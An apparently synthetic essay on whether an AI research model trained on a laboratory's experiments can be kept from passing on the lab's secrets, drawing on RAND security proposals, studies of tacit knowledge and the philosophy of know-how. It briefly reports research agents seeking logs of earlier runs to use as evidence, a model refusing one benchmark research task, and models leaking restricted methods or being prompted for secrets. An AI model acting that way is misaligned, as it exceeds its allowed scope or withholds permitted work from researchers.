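# Whether an AI's research competence can be separated from the secrets that trained it

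## The argument in four premises

AI laboratories have two kinds of secret to protect. One is the finished model, a very large file on a server. The other is the know-how that went into it: which training methods work, which fail, and at what scale a good idea stops working. The standard way to protect know-how in people's heads has long been to tell each employee only what the job requires.

Laboratories now also use AI models to do research, and a laboratory can train such a model on the results of its own past experiments. The worry is that the old protection then stops working, because the training may give the model an ability to identify what is worth trying. Nobody can delete that ability the way they can delete a document, and everyone who works with the model benefits from it. Whether this worry is sound depends on several easily conflated claims, which are easier to judge separately.

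### Weights, training and prompts

A language model is a program that receives text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers (billions of them in a large model) that the program combines with the incoming text at each step. Training sets these numbers. In the simplest case, the training software presents an example, measures how probable the model made the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A single example usually changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, so there is no separate record of it to find and delete afterwards.

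A laboratory can let a model benefit from an experimental record either by putting the record in the prompt or by training the model on it. An experimental record is a written entry that gives the setting of an experiment, the change someone tried and the measured result. The prompt is the text a user supplies when the model runs, and it shapes the answer without changing the weights.

A record is easy to leave out of a prompt, but knowledge in a model's weights can't be withheld the same way. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More, No Less* that putting less in the prompt removes no knowledge from the model, and that the large AI firms give every user the same weights.

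Intelligence agencies already have to deal with the difference between secrets in a model's weights and secrets in its prompt. They divide their secrets into compartments and give people access only to those they need, so that a single spy or leak exposes only one compartment. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes companies that try to fit language models into this system. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs one of them, told German that compartmentalization "goes out the window" once every analyst's assistant contains all of an agency's secrets. The companies therefore keep the secrets out of the weights. Their software searches a library that the analyst is cleared to use and adds what it finds to the prompt. An Iraq analyst gets reports on Iraq but gets nothing when asking about China.

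Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the problem to German as a Catch-22, because a model can't do its job if it has taken in too little information, but holds too much once it has taken in enough. She was talking about files, and the argument about research models applies the same dilemma to skill.

### What RAND counts as a secret

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published by the American research organisation RAND on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues set out how a laboratory might guard its algorithmic insights. They define these as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that make AI systems materially better in efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or a similar respect. The definition covers model design, the selection of training data, techniques applied after the main training, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper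 to run. Between 2012 and 2023, they note, algorithmic improvements together halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

An insight such as a tuning trick can also fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central principle of their scheme.

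They illustrate it with an invented Dr. Chen, who chooses training data at an invented company and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under need-to-know sharing, the head of the recipe team sends only a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. Stricter levels add codewords (ALPINE for the recipe, SUMMIT for the data), a log of every transfer and separate encryption keys. At the strictest level, the two teams sit in separate buildings and Chen does not know who works on ALPINE. At every level, the rules govern messages, such as a recipe, a summary or a file.

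The study excludes model weights, along with raw datasets, from its definition of an algorithmic insight. But it also lists weights among the places where an insight may be found, beside source code, design documents and the tacit knowledge of experts, and a footnote adds that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. These positions are consistent, because weights can contain an insight without being one. The exclusion rests on RAND's distinction between stolen weights, which give a thief the immediate use of one model, and a stolen insight, which gives a lasting ability to build better ones. That distinction blurs if the stolen model is itself a good AI researcher, because the thief can use it to build better models.

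Two of the 44 routes of attack in the study resemble the research-model problem. In one, a coding assistant that was trained on a company's entire codebase, or can search it, reveals restricted methods in its suggestions to people who are not allowed to open the files. In the other, a former employee may not recognise that what they know is proprietary. A model with research judgment from a laboratory's own experiments would have both problems, because it could reveal restricted methods to people without access to them and may not identify those methods as proprietary.

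### The premises

In numbered form the argument runs:

1. Much research competence is judgment that its holder cannot fully state.
2. Training a model on a laboratory's experiments builds that judgment into the weights.
3. Nobody can then remove the judgment, or wall it off, without losing the competence.
4. Whoever can use or copy the model gains the benefit of the laboratory's methods, even if the model never states one.

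Therefore need-to-know rules about facts do not compartment such a model.

The judgment in premise 1 is known in the field as research taste, which *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The paper distinguishes taste from implementation, which is the work of writing, debugging and running code. In its test, the model under examination only proposes experiments and draws conclusions, while a second model, the same in every trial, writes all the code. The best performer, Claude Opus 5.5, refused one of the eight research tasks. On the other seven, it got 2.25 times as much out of its computing budget as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.16 to 4.29). So taste can be measured separately from coding, and current models have a good deal of it.

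None of that tests the "cannot fully state" half of the premise, because a benchmark that scores choices doesn't measure whether the chooser could have explained them. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) starts from the idea that a model needs "an intuition of which ideas will work" before it can propose good ones. "Intuition" is a natural word to use here, but it isn't yet evidence that the model couldn't explain its choices. That evidence has to come mainly from studies of tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words.

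*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) provides a proof of concept for premise 2. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 pairs of past research ideas with known winners and gave it a tool for finding papers. The resulting system predicts which of two new ideas will work better. Its accuracy was 63.6% in a test of how well the skill generalised, where guessing would give 50%. The training data recorded how past ideas turned out, much as a laboratory's internal records do. Premise 2 leaves open whether private records would add much to what a model can learn from published work.

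The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the hardest to establish. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026) makes a legal version of the point, warning that once information has entered most language models, there is no reliable or practical way to withdraw it fully. That warning covers only information, whereas premise 3 needs the stronger claim that an attempt to remove the laboratory's lessons would also remove the skill.

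Premise 4 matters only for benefits that the secrecy was meant to protect. In general, people can benefit from knowledge without it leaking to them. A patient benefits from a surgeon's training without learning surgery, and a company that sells access to a chatbot sells the benefit of its secret methods without anyone calling it a breach. But while the chatbot's customer gets help with a tax form, the user of a research model gets help with building AI systems, which is the advantage the company kept its methods secret to protect. "Copy" in the premise covers both theft of the weights and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Neither requires the thief to read a secret, although Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects that a thief could prompt secrets out of a stolen model if its maker had trained it on internal documents.

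### Forty runs

To illustrate the premises, suppose a laboratory has the idea of presenting training examples from easy to hard instead of at random. It tests the idea with 40 runs in 20 matched pairs, five at each of four model sizes. In each pair, one run uses the new order and the other uses random order.

| Size of model (weights) | Pairs in which the new order wins |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 5 of 5 |
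| 500 million | 4 of 5 |
| 3 billion | 1 of 5 |
| 15 billion | 0 of 5 |

The laboratory has learned that the change helps small models and hurts large ones, and that the effect reverses somewhere between 500 million and 3 billion weights. This knowledge is worth money because a rival without it would probably try the change on small models first, since small runs are cheap, see it succeed, and then spoil an expensive large run with it.

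Suppose the laboratory trains two models. The first, the reciter, trains on an internal memo that states the finding. When asked about easy-to-hard ordering, it repeats the memo. It has declarative knowledge, which can be stated as a fact. The second, the ranker, trains on the 20 comparisons but never on the memo. The comparisons are mixed in with thousands of others from other projects, and each consists of two descriptions and a label for the winner. Months later, a researcher gives the ranker ten proposals for a model with 15 billion weights, and it ranks the proposal to sort the data by difficulty near the bottom. If the researcher asks why, the ranker may give a poor or wrong explanation. Its knowledge is procedural, which means knowing how to do something well, whether or not one can explain it.

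A security officer can guard against the reciter by writing down the forbidden sentence, keeping the memo out of the training data, blocking answers that contain the finding, and testing whether the block holds. With the ranker, there is no forbidden sentence to write down, because each answer only orders the user's own ideas. Yet a user with no clearance for the 40 runs still avoids the mistake those runs exposed, without having read anything about them.

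The ranker has a real counterpart, though one that learned from public material. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from published leaderboards, removed the results from the descriptions, and trained a fairly small model (8 billion weights) to output nothing but the winner. It picked correctly 77.1% of the time. GPT-5, without that training, managed 61.1%. A version that the researchers trained to write out its reasoning first reached 71.35%. So a model can acquire this kind of judgment from bare outcomes, with no explanation anywhere in what it learns from or produces. Yet the version that gave reasons did nearly as well, which should make one cautious about calling the judgment unstatable. (High accuracy does not establish that the written reasons are the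 ones that drove the choice, either.)

The 40-run case also illustrates premises 2 and 4 but doesn't support premise 1, because its lesson fits into a single sentence. A real laboratory would have thousands of lessons, many with exceptions that no one has written down. The case may also overstate how well the lesson is protected. The ranker doesn't state it, but someone could work out roughly where the turn comes by asking the ranker to rank the same change at many different sizes.

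### Three meanings of "cannot be separated"

The claim that a model's skill cannot be separated from the secrets behind it may mean any of three things, and it is easy to argue for one and conclude another.

Premise 2 asserts only the causal reading, that the secrets produced the skill. This is true of the ranker by construction. It doesn't follow that the skill still depends on the secrets, because an effect can outlast its cause, as when people learn to cycle with stabilisers and then ride without them. Nor does it follow that only these secrets could have produced the skill. A rival with enough computing power could do its own 40 runs and train the same ranker.

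The constitutive reading is much stronger. It holds that the skill consists of the secrets, in a form ready for use. To rate easy-to-hard ordering high for small models and low for large ones, on this view, just is to possess the lesson of the 40 runs. If so, no future technique will part the two, since there are not two things to part. For a single lesson I find no easy way around this, and the reader may not either

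The argument is less convincing for research competence as a whole. A ranker that lost one lesson would misjudge one family of proposals, but it might rank everything else as well as before. To extend the argument to the whole competence, one has to show either that competence consists largely of such lessons or that training entangles them so thoroughly that none can be removed alone.

The practical reading makes a claim about tools: no present method parts the skill from the secrets. That would be enough for premise 3, but only with a date attached, and people are working on it. Rauba and colleagues replace a model's large tables of weights with a product of two narrower tables, so that each layer becomes a sum of simple pieces:

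$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_i A_i$$

Here $B_i$ is a column of one table, $A_i$ is the matching row of the other, and $g$ is a setting the operator picks for each request. A lower $g$ leaves out the later pieces and reduces the range of computations the model can carry out. The researchers report that they could suppress chosen abilities this way with limited damage to others.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) instead uses a secret key that specifies how to rearrange the weights. The model runs in a public configuration until the key is applied, which rearranges the same weights to unlock the guarded abilities. The demonstrations include a new language, instruction following and recall of made-up facts, and the paper reports no leakage into the public configuration.

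Neither result refutes premise 3 so far, because a language and a set of made-up facts are not research judgment. The key does, however, expose an ambiguity in the premise. A locked tier works well as a compartment, since it preserves the competence for those who hold the key and withholds it from everyone else. But it doesn't give users a model that is both competent and ignorant of the secrets, which is the combination the argument rules out.

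### How far the conclusion reaches

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion applies only to rules about facts, not to rules about the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already propose a rule about the model. They say a laboratory should review any use of sensitive insights as training data, and should deploy the resulting model only inside the same security boundary as the insights. This treats the model as part of the compartment, like a researcher who works there.

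This works well as long as the experiments come from one compartment. Suppose Dr. Chen's company trains a single research model on the records of both ALPINE and SUMMIT. Chen asks it which of two data mixtures to try first, and its answer reflects what the recipe team found. No ALPINE file has moved, so the transfer log is empty. RAND's stricter levels include software that tags every file derived from a sensitive one and gives it the same restrictions. If applied consistently, the software would tag everything the model writes, and only people with clearance for both compartments could read its advice.

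The company could train a separate model for each compartment, but each model would lack what the other team had learned. Or it could keep the single model and let few people use it. If the premises are true, the more broadly a model is trained, the fewer people can be permitted to use it, and no rule about who may read which document will change that.

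## Research skills that papers and documents leave out

The idea that researchers know things they cannot put into words is much older than language models. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called what we cannot tell tacit knowledge. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, explains that the idea grew out of Polanyi's opposition to a campaign for state planning of scientific research. If the knowledge that advances science is so personal that only practising researchers can have it, then officials will always lack it and should leave researchers alone.

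People may leave some of what they know unsaid because words cannot convey it, or because nobody has asked. Premise 1 is that researchers *cannot* fully state their judgment, but most of the evidence from human scientists shows only that they *do not*.

### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at ordinary atmospheric pressure. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how the know-how to build one passed from one group of physicists to the next.

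In the summer of 1971 Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and he interviewed people at all of them. He later did interviews at the five North American laboratories that the technique had come from. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in Britain and searched grant applications and citations, and found no one he had missed.

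Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that learned the technique each learned it from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or people who moved between the two. Of the twelve transfers he mapped, four involved someone going to work at the other laboratory for a while. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed, and the physicists went back for another look.

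Contact with other laboratories mostly taught laser builders which details mattered. Collins later told Physics Today that a builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, leaving the wire to the laser too long for the laser to work. A builder who had visited another laboratory would copy the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the laser. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible. Two others built working lasers without it, one by filing the electrodes roughly by hand and the other, an American laboratory, by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

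The detail about the banister rail is short and easy to explain, but the source laboratory could not have passed it on because nobody there understood the device well enough to know how much precision it needed.

Concealment also makes the result harder to interpret. The early articles served mainly to claim priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never contains enough for someone else to do the work. Physicists were similarly guarded with visitors, and one said he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". A laboratory's failure to reproduce work from papers that deliberately omit details is therefore little evidence of whether those details can be put into words.

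Secrecy explains less well why every laboratory that taught another had its own working laser. Collins heard about two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. This suggests that the particulars were not enough, although two anecdotes can't establish what was missing. Contact was not strictly necessary, however. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version, and Collins accepts that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. He also concedes that he picked a field unusually well suited to his thesis, because it was so new that few physicists had learned its tricks as students.

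### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins later found a case in which both sides wanted the knowledge passed on, at least by the end. It concerned the quality factor (Q) of sapphire, which measures how long a crystal keeps ringing once it is set vibrating. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about 20 years, a Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but nobody outside Moscow had got beyond about 50 million.

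*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a group in Glasgow finally measured a high Q in sapphire. In 1998 members of the group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group worked for three more weeks on a crystal Checkhov had left behind, trying 20 ways of suspending it, but never got a reading above 20 million. Checkhov then checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal had never been as good as he had said. In the summer of 1999 he brought another, and after a week's work the reading passed 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present.

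To measure Q, the physicists hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, make it ring and record how slowly the ringing dies. Any energy that escapes into the thread spoils the reading. Checkhov's thread was much shorter than Glasgow's, and was fine silk rather than steel wire. He used a rougher vacuum in exploratory runs, which halved the waiting time. He greased the thread, sometimes by drawing it across the bridge of his nose. Above all, he kept changing small things for days before he would believe a disappointing number. The leader of the Glasgow group thought patience was the main thing they had learned.

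At least two of these tricks were already in print. A book by the Moscow group mentions that a fatty film, such as pork fat, matters where the thread touches the crystal. It also contains a drawing with a very short thread, but a reader could easily assume the drawing was schematic. Glasgow had used a different grease and long threads. A published detail can therefore fail to help readers who can't tell that they should take it literally.

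Collins defines tacit knowledge as things that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been, set out" in words or diagrams. He distinguishes five kinds, and the table gives his explanation of why each goes unsaid, with invented examples from AI research.

| Kind | Why it goes unsaid | What it might be in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Its holder keeps it back, or the journal has no room | The filter that removed bad training data |
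| Mismatched salience | The two sides attend to different details, so one doesn't tell and the other doesn't ask | A habit of restarting unstable runs, which everyone on the team takes for granted |
| Ostensive | Pointing conveys it and description doesn't | The look of an error graph shortly before a run fails |
| Unrecognised | Its holder doesn't know that it matters | An old default setting in the team's code |
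| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how, as they speak their native language | A sense that a result is too good to be true |

In the sapphire case, Collins found examples of every category except uncognizable knowledge. The length of the thread was an example of concealment or mismatched salience. Knowledge of the right amount of grease was partly ostensive, since an experimenter could judge the amount from the look of the band it left on the crystal but couldn't give a quantity.

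Contact supplied confidence as well as skill. The Glasgow group came back from Moscow convinced that the high readings were real, although they had not seen one, and this kept them working through months of failure. Another physicist told Collins much the same about a different laser that staff regularly built as an exercise: "Once you know it will go you can do it." Whether a result is achievable and roughly how much work it takes are plain facts, and Collins proposes that papers report them. He drafts an imaginary example in which a first success took 17 months and around 165 runs. A report like that would convey some of what the Glasgow group called patience.

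This evidence comes from a single episode that an observer watched closely, with no comparison case. Nobody knows whether Glasgow would have succeeded by working alone for another year. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result, using tungsten wire.

### Which kinds could survive in code and text

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins reclassified tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps people from stating it. Relational tacit knowledge could in principle be stated, but goes unstated because people keep secrets, misjudge what others need to hear, or have never noticed their own habits. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like keeping one's balance on a bicycle. A physicist can write down how the balancing works, but the rier can't use the formula. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society,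 and people acquire it by living there. Cycling through city traffic requires some of it, because the rider must know what other road users will expect.

Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reports that Collins treats individuals as parasites on this shared knowledge, and that he includes in it the kind of craft knowledge whose absence stops one laboratory from copying another. The sapphire study fits that classification badly. By Collins's own earlier account, most of the knowledge Glasgow lacked was relational, since the two groups already shared what he called a broad language of science.

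Somatic knowledge has little place in AI research, since launching a training run doesn't require steady hands or the right kind of skin. The capacitor on the bench has no close equivalent either, because a program and its settings are files, and a colleague who copies them also gets the default setting that nobody knew was important. Even when an experienced researcher teaches by pointing at a graph, there is some record, because the graph is a file too.

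AI research could have a great deal of relational knowledge. Files record which settings a team chose, but seldom why, what the team considered and dropped, or what somebody noticed in a graph that led to the next idea. Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, describe a similar gap in science generally. Researchers rarely document what didn't work, so that knowledge is passed on in conversation, and some of it is lost when a postdoc leaves. The paper adds that some tacit knowledge could be written down but isn't, as when nobody bothers to record the reason for a design choice. Georgescu and Narayanamurti see AI doing best in mathematics, which they single out as among the best documented of the sciences. That fits their view that the written record limits what models can learn, although mathematics also has the advantage that anyone can check an answer.

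AI agents that do research keep much better notes than people. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, a system built at the British funding agency ARIA that investigates simulated worlds with invented laws of nature. Its log holds every action and observation, along with the agents' written reasoning. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts and tried to use them as evidence, so the researchers had to isolate the runs from each other. A laboratory staffed largely by such agents would have few undocumented failures.

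Rowstron and Chadha also came close to testing whether research lessons can be passed on in writing. Albert had to find a good mixture of 40 ingredients in as few experiments as possible, using measurements that contained random error. In one set-up, it could write general advice for its later runs, such as to double-check a promising reading that might be luck. A filter removed exact quantities so that only strategy remained. Over 50 runs for each set-up, the researchers saw "surprisingly little automatic benefit" from adding this memory, or from letting Albert write its own programs. Written advice may convey little of the skill of experimenting, or the models may not have needed it because they had seen thousands of similar maxims in training. The experiment wasn't designed in a way that could separate these explanations.

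That leaves collective knowledge. AI researchers share a sense of which benchmarks are still informative, what counts as a fair comparison, and whose surprising results usually hold up. Newcomers learn this from the people around them, and also from text such as reviews, forum arguments and chat channels.

Some AI secrets can spread without any of this. RAND's experts thought an overheard phone call could have leaked the transformer idea, for example, whereas learning to build a TEA laser often took several calls. A laboratory's know-how presumably includes both kinds of secret, and premise 1 concerns only the kind that a phone call wouldn't give away.

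### Skills that die with their holders

If some knowledge exists only in the people who practise it, it should vanish when they stop. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) draw this conclusion about weapons designers in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. If the work ceased for so long that no younger generation learned it from the older one, later designers would still have the documents, but their task would be more like reinventing the weapons than copying them.

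The two sociologists rely partly on history. As MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*, the future director of the wartime American laboratory expected that about three experienced theorists and as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years of the first staffing plan, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Soviet designers later set out to copy the American design from a detailed description. This took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

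These histories support the thesis less than they seem to. The planners underestimated the work because they lacked knowledge, but much of what they lacked was explicit engineering knowledge. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi themselves note that the Soviet Union also had to create the necessary industry in a country devastated by war, so the four years don't measure how long it takes to acquire a skill.

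Their interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories bear more directly on judgment. The designers insisted that simulation software, in some cases up to a million lines long, had not removed the need for human judgment. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Dennis adds that American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative designer. Interviews like these establish what experts believe about their own expertise, but not that a serious attempt to write down their judgment would fail. Experts also have some interest in believing that it would.

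Declassified records of the Nth Country Experiment (National Security Archive, 2025) suggest otherwise. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory set newly qualified physicists to work on a weapon design using only the open literature. Three people took part over about three years, and a veteran of the laboratory told them afterwards that their design would have worked.

The managers of the experiment let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case an expert gave something away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". An expert's reaction to a proposal carries information even if the expert explains nothing. A user gets the same sort of hint when the ranker in the 40-run example puts their idea near the bottom of the list.

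The experiment shows that capable people could reconstruct a design without contact with anyone who had made one. It doesn't show that they could have produced the object, since nobody built it. The laboratory put the participants in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They brought whatever tacit skill a doctorate in physics gives, had decades of published research to draw on, and knew from the start that a solution existed. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument allows for most of this, since they grant that related fields can supply the relevant skills, that newcomers can learn from earlier successes how hard the task is, and that simpler routes may exist.

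Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but makes early failures more common and the whole effort slower and more expensive. This fits both bodies of evidence. For an AI laboratory, delaying rivals may be most of what secrecy can achieve, but algorithms improve so quickly that losing a year to trial and error would set a rival back considerably.

However, the argument about loss applies to skills held by people. When a designer retires, their skill is lost unless someone else has learned it. If training can put the same kind of judgment into a model's weights, the skill is stored in a file that can be kept indefinitely and that anyone with access can copy in full.

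### Mentors, and experts who explain themselves

Case studies can show how a skill passes from one person to another, but not how much it affects a research career. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, looked for this effect in records of nearly 40,000 scientists and 1,167,518 papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Scientists whose mentors later won prizes were two to four times as likely as similar scientists with other mentors to win a prize themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. Chemistry World reports that "stars" were scientists in the top quarter for citations.

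The most successful protégés worked on original topics rather than their mentors' and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor. This is easier to explain if mentors pass on something general, such as taste in problems, than if they mainly pass on facts about their own subject. Uzzi takes the first view. He told Kellogg Insight that mentors are valuable for their tacit knowledge, which they pass on best face to face.

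The data can't confirm that, because nobody measured tacit knowledge. The researchers matched protégés on the characteristics in their records, but a future prizewinner may choose students by signs that aren't recorded. Such a mentor may also give students introductions, money and a well-known name on a reference. Any of these could raise the odds of a prize, and none is a skill. The factor of two to four therefore reflects everything that comes with a good mentor, and research judgment could account for a large or small share of it.

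A more direct method is to count the steps that experts leave out when they explain a task. This requires a full list of the steps, which researchers can compile using cognitive task analysis, a family of interview techniques that draw out what experts do and how they decide. The list for one throat operation had 46 steps. On average, surgeons mentioned 44% of them when describing the operation without prompting, and 66% with prompting.

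| Type of step | Steps on the list | Share the surgeons left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

When the surgeons did mention an action, they usually named it without explaining how to do it. They described how to perform only 13% of the actions on the list. The usual explanation is that long practice makes steps automatic, so experts no longer notice them.

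The figure for decisions is the most relevant to research taste, which is largely the skill of deciding what to try, but it rests on only five steps. Still, the study shows that experts can leave out half or more of a procedure while sincerely trying to teach it. This suggests that if a laboratory asked its best researchers to write down everything they know, they would leave out much of it.

But every missing step is on a written list. A study with this design can find only omissions that someone else has put into words, so it can't reveal knowledge that people can't put into words. It also gives some reason to think such knowledge is rarer than the omissions suggest, because prompting alone recovered about ten of 46 steps.

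### Not yet written down

The same complaint applies to nearly all the evidence. "Tacit" often means only that nobody has written the thing down yet. Collins's definition explicitly includes such cases, and his two studies contain many of them. His articles describe the banister rail, the short thread and the grease in ordinary English. Dennis gives another example, the standard laboratory method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine to do it.

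Collins partly answers this by arguing that as long as a science keeps advancing, there will be new experiments that nobody fully understands, and people will pass on parts of them without knowing it. On this view, a laboratory at the frontier always has some tacit knowledge, though each piece of it may be tacit only temporarily.

Collins's more ambitious argument uses algebra. A pupil learning to solve equations must already know that the letter x means the same in chalk as in ink, and the same throughout one equation, but can stand for something different in the next. Anyone who tries to write out all the rules of this kind ends up listing every past use of x, and the pupil still can't learn from the list what to do with a new one. If that is right, no set of rules can capture certain kinds of knowledge. He held that people can acquire them only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation,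 as they acquire their native language.

Language models cast doubt on that last step. They learn to write idiomatic sentences and solve equations from text, without anyone first supplying the complete rules. Collins could reply that training is unconscious imitation, but then imitation doesn't require anyone's company. So there may well be knowledge that nobody can state as rules but that can still be passed on through writing with enough examples. A laboratory's experimental records are such examples, and they might convey to a model a judgment that nobody on the staff has ever put into words.

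The evidence from human researchers therefore supports a weaker premise than the argument began with: researchers have left much of what they know unstated, and some of it may be impossible to state. The difference hardly matters to a security officer today, because a need-to-know rule misses any lesson that no one has identified, whatever the reason. It could matter a great deal over a few years. If most of the lessons are merely unwritten, a laboratory can have people or AI agents go through its logs and write them down. The laboratory can then label, withhold and test for each lesson they find, as it would with any other secret.

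## Whether a skill is made of facts

If a laboratory writes down its unwritten lessons, it can restrict access to the list. Whether this also restricts access to the skill depends on whether the skill consists of facts. If it does, a long enough list would contain the whole skill, and the laboratory could decide who may see each entry. If it doesn't, people or models could have the skill without the list, even if the list were complete. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether skills consist of facts, and psychologists have studied whether people can have a skill without the facts that seem to go with it.

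### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing facts about it. He was attacking intellectualism, the view that people act intelligently only by first considering some statement, such as a rule, and then acting on it. On this view, he argued, nobody could ever do anything intelligently:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule for it, and does so intelligently.
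2. Considering a rule is itself an act, and people can do it well or badly. They may think of the wrong rule, for instance.
3. So the person must first consider a further rule about which rule to consider.
4. That act needs another one before it, and so on without end.
5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Ryle also imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule and maxim he can think of. The stupid player learns them all by heart and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, since he would have to apply that one too. Ryle thought science was much the same, and that a good experimenter shows skill "not in reciting maxims of technology but in making experiments".

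The usual reply is to reject step 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet. Someone leaving a room acts on the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing the door will open it, without putting that knowledge into words, even silently. If people can use a fact without considering it, the regress never starts, and a skill could still consist of facts that guide action directly.

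Ryle's defenders can rebuild his regress without assuming that people silently consider a fact before acting on it. People can use a fact cleverly or stupidly, and using it cleverly seems to take know-how. Intellectualists answer that using a fact is often more like a reflex than an act. They add that if using knowledge always took further know-how, then using know-how would too, and Ryle would face a regress of his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that modern intellectualists rely on mental representations, which Ryle never granted them in his argument.

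The chess example is persuasive however that dispute is resolved, and it applies to the reciter, the model in the 40-run example that had memorised a memo about easy-to-hard ordering. Suppose a user asks it about a plan to start with short, clean documents and add messy ones later. Having memorised the memo won't improve the model's answer unless it recognises the plan as easy-to-hard ordering.

### Knowing that this is a way to do it

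Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, revived intellectualism by arguing that knowing *how* is a kind of knowing *that*. Their argument starts from grammar. Someone who knows *where* to find a newspaper knows, of some place, that they can find one there. Knowing *when* and knowing *how* follow the same pattern. Maria knows how to swim if, for some way of swimming, she knows that it is a way for her to swim.

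An instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells Maria, "That is a way you could swim." Maria now knows this fact but still can't swim, which is a problem for the view that a skill is knowledge of facts. Stanley and Williamson therefore say that to know how to swim, she must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", that is, in a way that can guide her own movements.

Critics say this phrase brings back the know-how that the theory was supposed to explain. Carlotta Pavese, another intellectualist, tries to clarify it by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into steps that the machine can already carry out, so a machine that represents the task in this way can also do it. The comparison makes the idea less mysterious, but it also makes the special kind of fact look a lot like an ability.

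Other critics object to drawing conclusions about the mind from English grammar. Noë held in *Against intellectualism* (2005) that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. Russian has a verb for practical know-how that is separate from its verb for knowing facts and never takes a clause that states a fact. A Russian speaker can use the two verbs to say, without contradiction, that John knows how to play the piano but doesn't know how to do it. Intellectualists reply that the first half means only that John knows how people in general play.

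Intellectualism has a better argument, which doesn't depend on grammar. Someone who picks the right wire by luck hasn't defused a bomb intentionally, apparently because they didn't know that cutting that wire would work. If so, people who use a skill intentionally must know some facts about the methods they use. This shows that knowledge of facts accompanies skill, but a skill could still contain other things.

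Stanley himself later defended this more modest kind of view. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, argue that skill requires knowing a large and growing stock of facts, along with a precision of movement that comes from practice and isn't factual knowledge. Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, add that knowledge also depends on skill. Their example is a scientist who knows that one theory is better than another through her skill at assessing theories.

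### What a list could protect

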